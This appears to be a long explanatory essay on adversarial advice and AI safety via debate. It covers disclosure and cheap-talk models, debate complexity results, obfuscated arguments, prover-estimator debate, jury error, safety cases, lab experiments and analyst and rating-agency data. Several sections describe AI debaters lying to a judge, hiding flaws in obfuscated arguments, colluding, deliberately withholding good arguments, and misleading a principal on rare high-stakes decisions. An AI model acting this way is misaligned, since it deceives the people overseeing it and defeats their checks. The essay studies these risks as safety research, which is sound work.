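If a treasury has the same options but wants the minister's confidence as low as possible, its silence is some evidence that the scheme is good, even after an ordinary search, because it would have shown any proof that the scheme was bad. When both are silent, she is now 37.5 per cent confident. The agency's proof would therefore add only 62.5 points, which makes the extra effort worth 6.25, less than it costs. If the treasury searched thoroughly, the effort would be worth even less. The same is true for the treasury, so both settle for ordinary searches. If the minister has to approve or refuse the scheme, she is wrong 15 per cent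 of the time with the agency alone and 25 per cent with both.

Like advisers for whom showing evidence is expensive, an agency that knows the scheme is good expects its rival's evidence to help convince the decision maker. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) give the general theorem behind this in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that every point of confidence is worth the same to an adviser. An agency that gains only if the minister's confidence passes some threshold might search harder when it faces a rival. The result also depends on the cost of searching. If a thorough search cost 4 in this example, both advisers would search thoroughly, but the minister would still err 15 per cent of the time, no less often than with the agency alone.

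### Disagreement as a reason to search

Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, asked which single adviser a principal should choose when advisers differ in what they believe. In their main model, the adviser wants the same thing as the principal but starts with a different estimate of the facts. Suppose the minister expects road repair to need a budget of 5, her adviser expects 6, and each attaches a variance of 1 to the estimate. A survey also has an error variance of 1, so each would move their estimate halfway to the survey's figure. The table gives the adviser's expected squared loss if everyone sees the result of any survey. In the rows where the adviser wants more, the adviser's preferred budget is 1 above whatever the roads need.

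| Adviser | Loss without a survey | Loss with one | Gain from a survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the minister | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expects 6 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Expects 6 and sets the budget himself | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expects 5 but wants 1 more | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Expects 6 and wants 1 more | 5 | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| Expects 4 but wants 1 more | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The adviser who expects 6 gets most of his 1.25 gain from persuading the minister, because he believes a survey will move her towards his view. Letting him set the budget removes that motive, so delegation can reduce his effort. An adviser who only wants more money has no reason to expect a survey to support him, and he gains no more from one than an adviser who agrees with the minister. An AI advocate whose developer assigns it a side is probably more like the adviser who only wants more money than the one who expects 6.

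If the adviser can hide the survey, he also searches to avoid suspicion, since the minister treats his silence as a sign of a low figure. But he is less candid. In the example, he hides a survey if showing it would lower her budget by up to 1 from what she would choose after silence. He shows it if the budget would fall by more, because hiding it would leave the budget too high even for him. Che and Kartik proved that a small difference of opinion is always better than none, because it barely reduces candour and noticeably increases effort. They could not prove the same for a small difference in what the adviser wants.

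### When a second advocate is worth its cost

Suppose the minister already pays the agency to look for evidence for expanding, at an expected cost of 1. Adding the treasury costs 1 more and changes her decision in 30 per cent of cases, from expansion to the status quo in 9 per cent and from the status quo to cuts in 21 per cent. She should hire the treasury if these changes are worth more than 3.33 each on average. If she can only approve or refuse, the treasury costs 0.3 and changes 9 per cent of decisions, so the threshold is the same.

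These figures hold only if she sets the advocates' rewards and gives them different things to look for. If their stakes are fixed and both investigate the same question, she may get less effort from each and pay for the same work twice.

She must also recognise real evidence. Suppose an advocate with none can still convince her 30 per cent of the time. Searching then raises its chance of convincing her only from 0.3 to 0.51, and its rival, if it also searches, has the same 0.51 chance. To keep both searching, she has to raise the reward for a win to 9.72, and the two advocates together cost her 4.9 instead of 2. If an advocate without evidence could always convince her, no reward for winning would make anyone search. Developers who reward an AI critic whenever the judge accepts its objection face the same problem.

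The advocates must not share their rewards either. With a reward of 4.76 each, honest competition leaves them no profit. If they agree that one will withdraw whenever both have evidence, they collect a reward 51 per cent of the time and share a profit of 0.43. The minister then pays 2.43 and makes the wrong decision in 9 per cent of cases, as she would with a single neutral investigator who hides evidence.

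## Models of debate before a judge who cannot follow the whole argument

In most of the economic models, the judge lacks only facts. Computer scientists have studied a judge who also lacks the time or ability to follow the reasoning. Unlike a roads agency, which cares how much the minister spends, a debater in these models wants only to win, and whatever it gains its opponent loses. The judge therefore doesn't need to know how either debater is biased, and the debaters cannot both gain from a deal as long as their rewards stay exactly opposed.

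### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) began this line of work by proposing a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems see the same question, and each states the answer it chooses to defend. Both may choose the same answer, so neither has to argue for something false. They then take turns making short statements, and a person picks the winner. After training, the developer can ask for an answer and skip the debate.

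Irving and colleagues' proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday, and one debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second points out that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears a tiny part of what could be said about the two places. But if each debater always picks its strongest reply, the outcome of this exchange is evidence of how the others would have ended. Similarly, an amateur can watch two Go professionals play one game and learn which is probably better, without understanding their moves.

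### A dispute over 1,024 steps

Suppose an AI delegate presents a 1,024-step calculation that gives a road budget of 700, when the correct result is 640. The minister can check any single step but has no time to check them all. A rival has done the same calculation.

The delegate must state its result after step 512. It says 350, which matches the rival's figure. Going from a correct 350 to an incorrect 700 requires a mistake in the second half, so the rival picks that half. The delegate must then state its result after step 768, and it says 540. The rival's figure is 500, so there must be a mistake in steps 513 to 768, and the rival picks those. Whatever the delegate says at each midpoint, one of the two halves starts from a correct figure and ends at a wrong one.

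Each choice halves the disputed stretch, so starting from 1,024 steps, ten choices leave one step, which the minister checks. If the delegate had been honest, every figure it gave would have been true, and the last step would have been correct wherever the rival pointed. If the minister had instead checked ten steps at random, and only one of the 1,024 was wrong, she would have had about a 1 per cent chance of finding it.

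### What the complexity result covers

The theory replaces the human judge with a procedure H that runs in *polynomial time*, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If H has to answer alone, it can settle only fairly easy questions. If one debater may submit a statement x for H to check, the judge can settle the class of questions called NP, where a "yes" has a short proof. The factors 83 and 97 are a proof of this kind that 8,051 is not prime. If an opponent may reply and the two keep alternating, the answer is "yes" exactly when

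∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₂ … H(q, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …) = 1.

The first debater can win if it has an opening statement that leaves it able to respond to whatever the opponent says, turn after turn, until H rules in its favour. With a polynomial number of turns, this covers PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needed exponentially many steps. One example is who wins a game of Go with a limit on the number of turns. Most theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

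The theorem assumes that each debater finds the best possible statement, however much computation that takes, and that the judge carries out H without mistakes. Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy and do not expect real systems to answer every question in PSPACE. They tested debate only on images of handwritten digits, where it made a simple judge more accurate. They concluded that debate works above some level of judging ability, and that nobody knew whether people reach that level. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still treats whether people reach it as a question for experiments with people.

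### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The rival in the budget dispute knew where to point because it could redo the first 512 steps and compare. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between humans about physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build what they called an *obfuscated argument*, with a fatal error that was very hard to locate even when both sides knew the conclusion was false.

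A liar can win a debate with a false argument if the honest debater cannot find the flaw in it. For example, fast tests show that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is not prime, but nobody is known to have found its factors. The liar claims that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but has to guess which, because a reliable way to tell would also let it factor the number. The liar then splits the chosen range again, and this repeats until the judge is looking at a small range, which almost always contains no factor.

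The liar can attack the honest argument in the same way, by insisting that the proof behind the fast test must contain an error somewhere. The judge then faces two long arguments, and each debater says the other's has a flaw but cannot say where. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this particular trick would work, because the honest debater might convince the judge that testing for primes is much easier than finding factors. But they could build obfuscated arguments that looked just like honest ones for all the physics questions they were studying.

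The liar needs no special knowledge to use this method. It asserts a supporting claim that sounds relevant and would have about an even chance of being true if the liar's answer were wrong, then defends that claim with another chosen the same way, and so on. The liar ends up either defending something true or holding false premises from which it can easily derive a false conclusion, though neither debater knows which premises are false.

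Shin's burden of proof would help here if the judge knew how likely the honest debater was to find an existing flaw. She could then decide whether to hold a failure to find one against that debater. But the honest debater may be unable to show her how likely it was to find a flaw, for instance if its only reason to distrust the liar's argument is that it has seen many similar ones.

Random checks are a partial substitute. If one wrong step among 1,024 can ruin the argument, the judge must check 973 steps to have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. If the conclusion survives unless at least a tenth of the steps are wrong, 50 random checks will expose a false conclusion more than 99 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small or robust to a few errors. In complexity terms, debaters with limited computing power can establish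 only conclusions in the class MA, which is like NP except that the judge may check at random. Barnes and Christiano thought many important decisions lack small or robust arguments, because experts are often rightly confident of things they could not justify step by step to a layperson.

### Writing out the whole argument

One reply is to make the delegate write out its whole argument in a form that a person could check. The rival reads it all and points to a wrong step, and the judge checks only that step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) proved in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the honest side can then win with little more computation than it needs to solve the problem, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments does not grow with the length of the argument. If an AI system drafted a long contract, a person would need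 to judge only a few of its sentences.

The rival must also be able to catch a delegate that contradicts itself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use *cross-examination*, in which the rival questions separate copies of the delegate that cannot communicate, so a lying delegate has to keep its answers consistent without knowing what the other copies said. Barnes and Christiano had introduced the method to deal with ambiguous claims. When the debaters have unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to the larger class NEXP, where proofs may be exponentially long.

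People often disagree about a single step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let the delegate state probabilities. In their example, the delegate is an AI system that reviews research on caffeine and learning and excludes a study as flawed. It must predict what share of human raters would agree, say three quarters. If the rival objects, raters look at the study, and the delegate wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

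Here the guarantee needs an additional assumption, because tiny errors over many steps can add up to a wrong conclusion. If the probability of each human judgment shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must shift by at most Kδ, for some constant K that does not depend on the argument's length. The number of human judgments grows with K², and even at K = 1 the published protocol draws about 20 million samples of human judgment on the disputed step. This figure comes from a worst-case proof, and a computer-checked version of the theorem uses different constants, but it shows that the number of judgments can be impractically large even when it does not grow with the argument's length.

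The main drawback is that the delegate must write the argument out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version a person can check may be far too long to write, even when the AI system's own reasoning is short. An AI system that recognises a failing bridge from patterns in thousands of surveys might never be able to explain its reasons in steps a minister could check. The delegate would then have to present its argument one branch at a time, which would make obfuscated arguments possible again.

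### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

A later protocol, from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), keeps the branching but changes what each side has to do. The *prover* splits its claim into subclaims, and the *estimator* only gives each subclaim a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the two debate that subclaim in the same way. If neither can locate a flaw, the estimator wins.

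In the RSA-2048 example, the estimator can give a probability of 0.5 to each of the liar's claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. The conclusion needs both to be true, so its probability is at most 0.5 and the argument fails. To rescue it, the liar would have to show that one of the two probabilities is too low, but the liar doesn't know where the factors are either. The liar therefore loses, whereas under the older rules the honest side lost if nobody could find the flaw.

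The proof shows that an estimator with not much more computing power than the prover can always produce probabilities that the prover cannot tell from the true ones. It constructs this estimator by playing the prover against itself many times, which works only once the prover's strategy is fixed. The estimator therefore has to adapt to the prover during training, rather than the reverse. The main results cover yes-or-no questions where the correct answer, whichever it is, has a proof that a person could check given enough time.

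Some honest arguments also fail under the protocol. Suppose a sound argument rests on 100 subclaims, all true, and the estimator gives each a probability of 0.99. The prover cannot win by disputing any single figure, because an error of 0.01 is too small to matter. But if the conclusion depends on all 100 subclaims, and they are independent, its probability is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If any 60 true subclaims are enough for the conclusion, the argument still succeeds. Under the estimator's probabilities, the expected number of false subclaims is 1, so the chance that more than 40 are false is at most 1 in 41, even if the subclaims are not independent.

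Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume *stability*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims do not greatly change the probability of the conclusion. An honest prover needs just one stable argument to win. If none exists, the protocol rejects a true claim, but a false claim still loses on average, so instability makes the protocol less useful to the principal but not less safe. The protocol then resembles the sceptical judge in the disclosure models, who refuses every proposal that comes without proof. The loss of usefulness could be large, since Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments about physics were also long, and that one wrong step could often ruin them. Three of the co-authors found and corrected an error in how an earlier version of the theorem defined stability. That version used probabilities that depended on other subclaims, whereas the version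 of July 2026 uses the probability of each subclaim by itself.

### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked how many bits of a debate and its question a judge must read to rule correctly. They use the method of pointing to an error. One debater writes down the result of every step, where a step is a simple logical operation on two bits. The other writes the position of a wrong result. The judge reads the position and then three bits, the step's two inputs and its result. If there are 1,024 steps, the position takes ten bits, so she reads 13 in all.

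| Steps in the argument | Bits the judge reads when the rival points to an error | Steps to check at random for a 95% chance of finding one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 13 | 973 |
| About 1 million | 23 | About 1 million |
| About 1 billion | 33 | About 1 billion |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, for every question debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. No judge can do much better, since a question whose answer depends on all of its n bits requires reading at least about log₂ n of them, and letting the judge read at random saves at most three bits. For a question of a million bits, they give a figure of about 20, whatever the question's difficulty, which is close to the minimum. Their general formula can give more, such as 43 bits if checking the debate would take n² operations.

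The theorem again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the error, so it does not cover obfuscated arguments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the result holds when the debaters have limited computing power, when the judge is a language model whose workings they cannot see, or when some steps call for human values. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) also treats human judgment as something a protocol should use sparingly. Reading few bits is easy only if each step is simple. A minister may find it much harder to decide whether an assumption about traffic growth is reasonable than to check a logical operation.

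### Judges who make the same mistakes every time

A dishonest debater who can steer the dispute to any step of the argument needs only one step that the judge gets wrong to win. Irving and colleagues worried about people's tendency to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showed more generally that systematic errors by the judge can let a dishonest debater win, and argued that a diverse jury could reduce the risk.

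Suppose that each juror misjudges one step in ten, the same steps each time, and that the jurors' errors are independent. A liar knows which steps each juror misjudges and can base its case on any of 1,024 steps. The table shows how often the liar can find a step that fools the majority.

| Jurors | Steps on which the majority is wrong | Chance that the liar has at least one to use |
|---|---|---|
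| 1 | 10% | Nearly 100% |
| 3 | 2.8% | Nearly 100% |
| 7 | 0.27% | 94% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 21 | 0.00014% | 0.14% |

The liar can nearly always beat a jury of seven, even though the jury is wrong about only one step in 370. Voudouris and colleagues therefore think a jury has to be robust against any claim an opponent could steer it to, not just accurate on average. If the jurors all misjudge the same steps, a jury of any size does as badly as one juror. Copies of one AI model may well misjudge the same steps, and Carro and colleagues found no reliable gain from larger panels of AI judges. Voudouris and colleagues leave open how to use jurors' confidence, whether jurors should talk to each other, and whether to mix people with AI systems.

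### What a safety case needs beyond the theorems

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Buhl and colleagues (2025) sketched one in which debate training helps to produce honest AI systems. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, name four things on which it depends:

- The judge must give a reward signal that developers can trust. She has to favour the right debater on questions whose answers nobody knows. Elasky and colleagues test only a narrower requirement, that debate helps a weak judge on problems whose answers a program can check.
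- Training must converge. The theorems describe what happens in equilibrium, and training may never get there. Irving and colleagues describe a cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to one that starts lying again.
- Training must explore enough. An honest winning strategy is no use if the system never tries it. A system might also hold back good arguments on purpose, like the pianist who can play better than she chooses to.
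- Obfuscated arguments must not decide the outcome. Prover-estimator debate offers a way to ensure this, at the price of rejecting true claims that have no stable argument.

Even if all four hold, the theory guarantees right answers only to almost all questions of the kind used in training. A delegate that misleads its principal on one decision in 10,000 could meet this standard, and a delegate that wanted to do harm would choose a decision where misleading its principal did the most damage.

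## Laboratory experiments with human advisers

When experimenters pay people to play these games, advisers mostly slant their advice in the direction the theory predicts, and some lie less than they could. The people they advise are a bigger problem, because they often can't work out what two slanted reports imply together.

### Two slanted reports on two issues

Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with multiple senders*, tested Battaglini's idea that a principal can learn everything from two advisers who are biased about different things. Their subjects were 249 students at New York University. In each round a computer picked one of 360 points on each of two circles. Two advisers saw both points, and each privately recommended a point on each circle. The principal knew the advisers' biases, saw their recommendations and chose a point on each circle. Each player earned $20 minus $8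 for every 45 degrees between the principal's choice and the player's own ideal points, with a minimum of $5. The players changed groups every round and took every role.

In the simplest arrangement, each adviser wanted a point 60 degrees too far round one circle but wanted the same point as the principal on the other. The principal only had to follow each adviser on the circle where their preferences matched. On a scale from 0 per cent for a blind guess to 100 per cent for the exact truth, the principals averaged 77 per cent. Their choices were exactly right on both circles 23 per cent of the time.

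Vespa and Wilson then rotated the biases so that neither adviser was neutral on either circle. In the fully rotated arrangement, adviser X wanted 45 degrees less on the first circle and 45 more on the second, and adviser Y wanted 45 more on both. Full revelation is still an equilibrium, but the principals averaged only 40 per cent, compared with 57 per cent in a half-rotated arrangement. Across the last five rounds of both arrangements, only one choice in 665 was exactly right.

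The advisers still exaggerated mainly in the direction of their own biases, so a principal could have corrected for much of the exaggeration. Suppose the truth is 100 on the first circle and 200 on the second. X exaggerates by its full bias and recommends 55 and 245. Y exaggerates by twice its bias and recommends 190 and 290. On the second circle both lean the same way, so the gap of 45 between their recommendations means that Y exaggerated by 45 more than X. On the first circle they lean in opposite directions, so the midpoint, 122.5, is too close to Y's recommendation by half of that difference, or 22.5, and the corrected figure is 100. The gap of 135 on the first circle is the sum of the two exaggerations, so they average 67.5. Subtracting that from the midpoint on the second circle, 267.5, gives 200.

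The principals treated each circle as a separate problem. Where the advisers leaned in opposite directions, most principals averaged the recommendations, giving more weight to the less biased adviser's. Where both leaned the same way, most took the lower recommendation and subtracted a fixed amount, often about the size of the smaller bias. In the example, these rules give 122.5 and 200, only one of which is correct. The table compares the principals' results with what they could have achieved from the same advice.

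| Arrangement | Achieved | Attainable with the best simple rule for each circle | Attainable by combining the circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half rotated | 57% | 75% | 81% |
| Fully rotated | 40% | 59% | 72% |

Principals therefore lost 6 points in one case and 13 in the other by failing to combine the circles. They lost another 18 or 19 points by doing worse than the best simple rule. In the fully rotated arrangement, for example, 28 per cent of choices on the first circle were on the wrong side of it. Some principals also compromised between two advisers' recommendations when they knew that only one adviser was neutral. Extra practice made no substantial difference in sessions where participants played three times as many final rounds as principal.

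The models assume that the principal draws the correct inference from what she hears, which did not happen here. The outcome was also not an equilibrium, because an adviser facing a principal who averages the advice can gain by exaggerating more.

In the road budget example, exaggeration need not lead to very bad decisions. Suppose the minister always spends the average of the two figures, and the agency and the treasury each have a bias of 0.1 in opposite directions. If the need is 0.3, the treasury says 0 and the agency says 0.8, so she spends 0.4. If it is 0.5, they say 0 and 1, and she spends 0.5. Over the whole range of needs, her expected loss is about 0.009, the same as when she lets the agency decide subject to a ceiling. But she has to stick to averaging, because the advisers will change what they say if she starts correcting for their exaggeration.

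Vespa and Wilson suggest that whoever controls the terms of a discussion could frame the issues to resemble the simplest arrangement. A principal with two AI advisers could do this by choosing which questions to put to each.

### Confining each adviser to one question

Lai and colleagues ran a much simpler version with 492 students at National Taiwan University, who kept the same role for 50 rounds and earned about $28 on average. The truth was either left or right and either up or down, and the principal chose one of the four combinations, so a blind guess would be right 25 per cent of the time. With two advisers, full revelation was an equilibrium in every version.

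| Version | Principal found the truth, last 30 rounds |
|---|---|
| One adviser | 39% |
| Two advisers | 48% |
| One adviser who always agrees with the principal on one question | 45% |
| Two advisers who each always agree with the principal on one question | 73% |
| Two advisers as in the second row, but each may speak only about its own question | 84% |

A second adviser helped in both comparisons, but with two advisers who could say anything, the principal was still wrong about half the time in the basic game. In that game, an adviser's favourite outcome sometimes differed from the principal's on both questions. For example, when the truth was left and down, the first adviser wanted right and up. According to the theory, the first adviser should still have truthfully reported "left", because the other adviser would report "down" and so rule out right and up. Instead, first advisers recommended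 right and up 47 per cent of the time.

The lie often went unpunished. When the second adviser recommended left and down, the principal should have followed the first adviser only on left or right and the second only on up or down, and so chosen right and down, which paid the liar nothing. Principals did this 52 per cent of the time, but 33 per cent of the time they chose right and up, as the liar wanted. On average, an adviser in this position earned 21.2 points from recommending its favourite and 21.3 from telling the truth.

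Restricting the first adviser to "left" or "right" and the second to "up" or "down" raised the principal's success rate from 48 to 84 per cent. In theory it should make no difference, since honest advisers need only these words. The principals followed the advice at least 91 per cent of the time, and the advisers with most reason to lie told the truth in 79 to 89 per cent of cases, up from 33 to 43 per cent. The restriction worked by removing contradictions that the principals did not know how to handle.

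Contradictions returned when the experimenters ruled out right and down, one of the four combinations. If one adviser said "right" and the other said "down", the principal knew that someone was lying but not who. To keep both advisers honest, she would have to respond by choosing left and up at least 80 per cent of the time, although this fits neither report. The principals chose it 21 per cent of the time. Otherwise they mostly believed one adviser or the other, which rewarded lying. The share of rounds in which the advice and the decision both matched the truth fell from 84 to 50 per cent. Full revelation in several of the models depends on a response to contradictions that a sensible person would not choose, and the principals in this experiment rarely chose it.

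Single advisers in these games mostly revealed as much as the theory predicts. Lai and colleagues note that single advisers in earlier experiments revealed more than predicted, and suggest that people find it easier to avoid outright lies when they can be truthful about one part of the problem.

### Opposed advisers on a single issue

A second adviser did not help when there was only one issue to decide. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* describes an experiment with the same kind of payoffs as the road budget example. The truth was a number between 0 and 1, and two advisers with opposite biases of equal size sent recommendations at the same time. The advisers' biases were large in some groups and small in others. For comparison, other groups had a single adviser.

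In the laboratory, the principals did no better with two advisers than with one, to within statistical error, at either level of bias, although the theory predicts a large benefit from the second adviser. With a bias b of 0.1, the minister's expected loss is 0.031 with one adviser. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* gives a loss of 16b³/3, or about 0.005, for Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium with two advisers. In Krishna and Morgan's more informative equilibrium, the loss is zero.

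The experimenters call the cause the *confusion effect*. A principal with one adviser tended to follow the recommendation, which was slanted but still informative, and so avoided large errors. A principal who received two conflicting recommendations tended to ignore both and so decided without using anything the advisers knew. A second adviser also had less room to improve decisions because single advisers were more truthful than the theory predicts.

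Larger biases made the principals worse off, which fits Gilligan and Krehbiel's equilibrium better than full revelation, where small enough biases do no harm. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* reports no evidence that the closed rule, which bars amendments, drew out more information than the open rule. The principals earned more under the open rule when the biases were small.

A principal who consults two AI systems could get the same result. If she gives up whenever they disagree, a single system with a known slant may serve her better than two.

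### Experts before lay jurors

Boudreau and McCubbins (2008), in *Nothing But the Truth*, gave the principal some ability to judge the question herself. Their jurors answered maths problems from the SAT, an American university admissions test. Each problem had two possible answers and a 60-second limit. A right answer earned 50 cents, a wrong one cost 50 cents, and a blank cost nothing. Before each problem, the experimenters picked two participants as experts, showed them the correct answer and let each tell the jurors "a" or "b". One expert gained when the jurors were right, and the other had conflicting interests. The jurors knew this but not which expert was which.

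In theory the jurors should learn nothing, because the expert with opposed interests can always contradict the other and the jurors cannot tell them apart. But in the experiment, jurors who heard the experts did better than a control group who worked alone. The gain came from problems on which both experts told the truth. The jurors seemed to assume that two experts who agreed must be right.

Trusting the two experts when they agree is sound if the friendly expert never lies, because they can then agree only on the truth. But the jurors benefit only when the hostile expert is honest against his own interest. Suppose a juror who works alone is right 60 per cent of the time. If the hostile expert tells the truth on 40 per cent of problems, her success rate rises to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6, or 76 per cent. If he always lies, it stays at 60 per cent. The advisers therefore departed from the theory in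 a way that helped the jurors. An AI advocate that had learned to win would not help them in this way, and two advocates with the same bias could mislead them by agreeing.

Boudreau and McCubbins found further gains when they fined experts for lying or threatened to verify their statements. Small fines often worked as well as large ones, and adding a small fine to the threat of verification made the experts much more truthful. These results agree with the models that include a penalty for lying.

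In another group, the experts could exchange reasons for their answers. Their statements always conflicted, so the jurors could not rely on agreement, and the experts were no more truthful than before. Yet the jurors improved more than when the experts gave no reasons. This result is the closest in these experiments to debate between AI systems, because the jurors gained from the arguments themselves. But the jurors might have solved the problems alone. Their scores on the test's maths section ranged from the 27th percentile to a perfect mark, and a student who can nearly solve a problem can often recognise a good reason for the answer.

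### Who holds the hidden fact

In an adversarial hearing the parties question each other, and in an inquisitorial one the judge does the questioning. Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek (2000) compared experimentally how well the two procedures brought out hidden facts. The judge's questioning worked better when only one party knew the fact and its opponent had no clue, but the parties' questioning worked better when the opponent had some clue.

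A plausible reason is that a party with a clue has a motive to ask questions and knows which ones to ask, while an opponent with no clue has only the motive. This matches the disclosure models, in which an opposed advocate helps a credulous judge only if it can prove what the delegate hides. It also suggests that opposition would help little against an AI delegate whose rival cannot see its records. If the judges had treated a party's silence as harshly as the unravelling argument requires, who asked the questions should have mattered less.

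In *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, Block and Parker (2000) studied hearings in which the decisive fact never came out. They used their data to test Shin's prediction that the two systems decide such cases in systematically different ways.

### What students and small stakes leave untested

Advisers in these experiments stood to earn only fifty cents a problem or a few tens of dollars a session, which gives them little reason to lie if lying makes them uncomfortable. The advisers whose honesty helped Boudreau and McCubbins's jurors might have been less honest if more money had been at stake. The experimenters also kept the players anonymous and changed their partners, so no adviser could build a reputation or arrange a deal with another. Professional advocates can do both, and so can AI agents that meet repeatedly and remember past meetings.

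Short experiments could understate or overstate how well principals find the truth. In the last ten rounds of Lai and colleagues' basic game with two advisers, principals found the truth 58 per cent of the time and were still learning. In a version that only swapped the labels of some outcomes, they stayed at 46 per cent. With more experience, advisers might also learn to exaggerate more when principals average their reports, which Vespa and Wilson's students had little time to discover.

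The experimenters also told the principals which biases the advisers had, or at least that one adviser was friendly and the other hostile. Someone who relies on an AI delegate may not know even that. Even with this help, the principals made poor use of conflicting advice, though this may be fairly easy to fix. Vespa and Wilson's correction takes a few lines of arithmetic, and a simple program could apply it every time, but it would still need the biases as input.

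No program of that kind helps a judge who cannot follow the advisers' reasoning. In all of these experiments, the advisers' advantage was a fact the experimenters had given them. The same students often played both roles, so advisers and principals were equally able on average. Even Boudreau and McCubbins's experts were no better at maths than the jurors. Nobody in these experiments had to judge between two arguments, neither of which they could follow, or faced an adviser skilled enough to find out which mistakes they tended to make.

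## Records from finance, courts and government

The students in the laboratory experiments risked a few dollars, whereas professional advisers have careers and fees at stake. There are good records of professional advice in finance, because stock analysts and credit-rating agencies put their opinions in writing and investors eventually learn how the companies did. Two studies of these records seem to contradict each other. In one, analysts' forecasts got worse when they lost a rival, and in the other, credit ratings got worse when the agencies gained one.

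### Analysts who lost a rival

Brokerage analysts forecast companies' earnings for investors. Their forecasts are usually too high, partly because companies give their banking business to brokerage houses whose analysts are positive about them. Comparisons between companies with many analysts and those with few are misleading, because analysts tend to avoid companies whose prospects they dislike.

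Hong and Kacperczyk, in *Competition and Bias* (2010), avoided this problem by studying mergers between brokerage houses. If both houses had an analyst covering the same company, the merged house usually kept only one, for reasons unrelated to the company. They found 15 such mergers between 1984 and 2005, affecting 948 companies, and compared each company with others of similar size, valuation, past returns and analyst coverage.

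The affected companies had about 21 analysts on average and lost about one. Around the mergers, the average forecast exceeded actual earnings by about 2.8 per cent of the share price. The table shows how much this overstatement grew after a merger, relative to the comparison companies.

| Analysts before the merger | Growth in overstatement, as a share of the price | The same on a $50 share |
|---|---|---|
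| 5 or fewer | 0.78 points | 39 cents |
| 6 to 20 | 0.17 points | 8.5 cents |
| More than 20 | 0.03 points | 1.5 cents |
| All companies | 0.13 points | 6.5 cents |

The figure for all companies is only weakly significant, and the one for companies with more than 20 analysts could be due to chance. But overstatement grew after 12 of the 15 mergers. It also grew by 0.11 points among analysts at houses not involved in the mergers, so the increase did not come just from merged houses keeping their more optimistic analysts. Overstatement did not change for companies with an analyst at only one of the merging houses.

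One of the two explanations Hong and Kacperczyk offer is that a larger group of analysts is more likely to include one independent enough to publish bad news, which forces the others to follow. In October 2007 Meredith Whitney, then a little-known analyst, warned that Citibank might go bankrupt. More than twenty analysts covered the bank, and others reported the same problems only after she had.

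The other explanation is that it costs a company more to influence many analysts than a few. Suppose an analyst who breaks bad news while everyone else stays positive gains a reputation worth 10. The company then has to offer each analyst at least 10 to stay positive, or at least 50 in total for five analysts and 200 for twenty. Losing an analyst had the largest effect where there were fewest analysts. It should have made little difference there if small groups had found it easy to collude.

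These analysts had similar biases, since they all gained by pleasing the companies. But companies announce their actual earnings every year, which is a check on the analysts that models of cheap talk leave out.

An increase in competition had the opposite effect to the mergers. Jame, Markov and Wolfe studied companies that joined Estimize, a website that collects earnings forecasts from the public. Analysts' short-term forecasts for these companies became less biased and more accurate. The improvement was greater where few analysts had been competing before and where the forecasts on Estimize were more accurate. Analysts' longer-term forecasts and recommendations did not become less biased.

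### Rating agencies that gained a rival

A credit rating grades how likely a borrower is to default on its debts, from AAA down to D. Investors use the ratings for free, while the companies that issue the debt pay the agencies. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), dominated the industry for most of its history. Regulators often argued that more competition would improve the ratings.

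Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used the expansion of a third agency, Fitch, to test this. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one rating in ten in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but its share grew much faster in some industries than in others. They compared Moody's and S&P's ratings in industries where Fitch was gaining share with their ratings elsewhere.

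As Fitch's share rose, the two older agencies gave more generous ratings. A typical difference in its share (14 percentage points) was associated with a rating one step higher for about one company in five, or one in nine when Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself over time. Ratings also became less useful for predicting the interest rates that bonds paid. Companies with speculative ratings, the lower half of the scale, were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with better ratings where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

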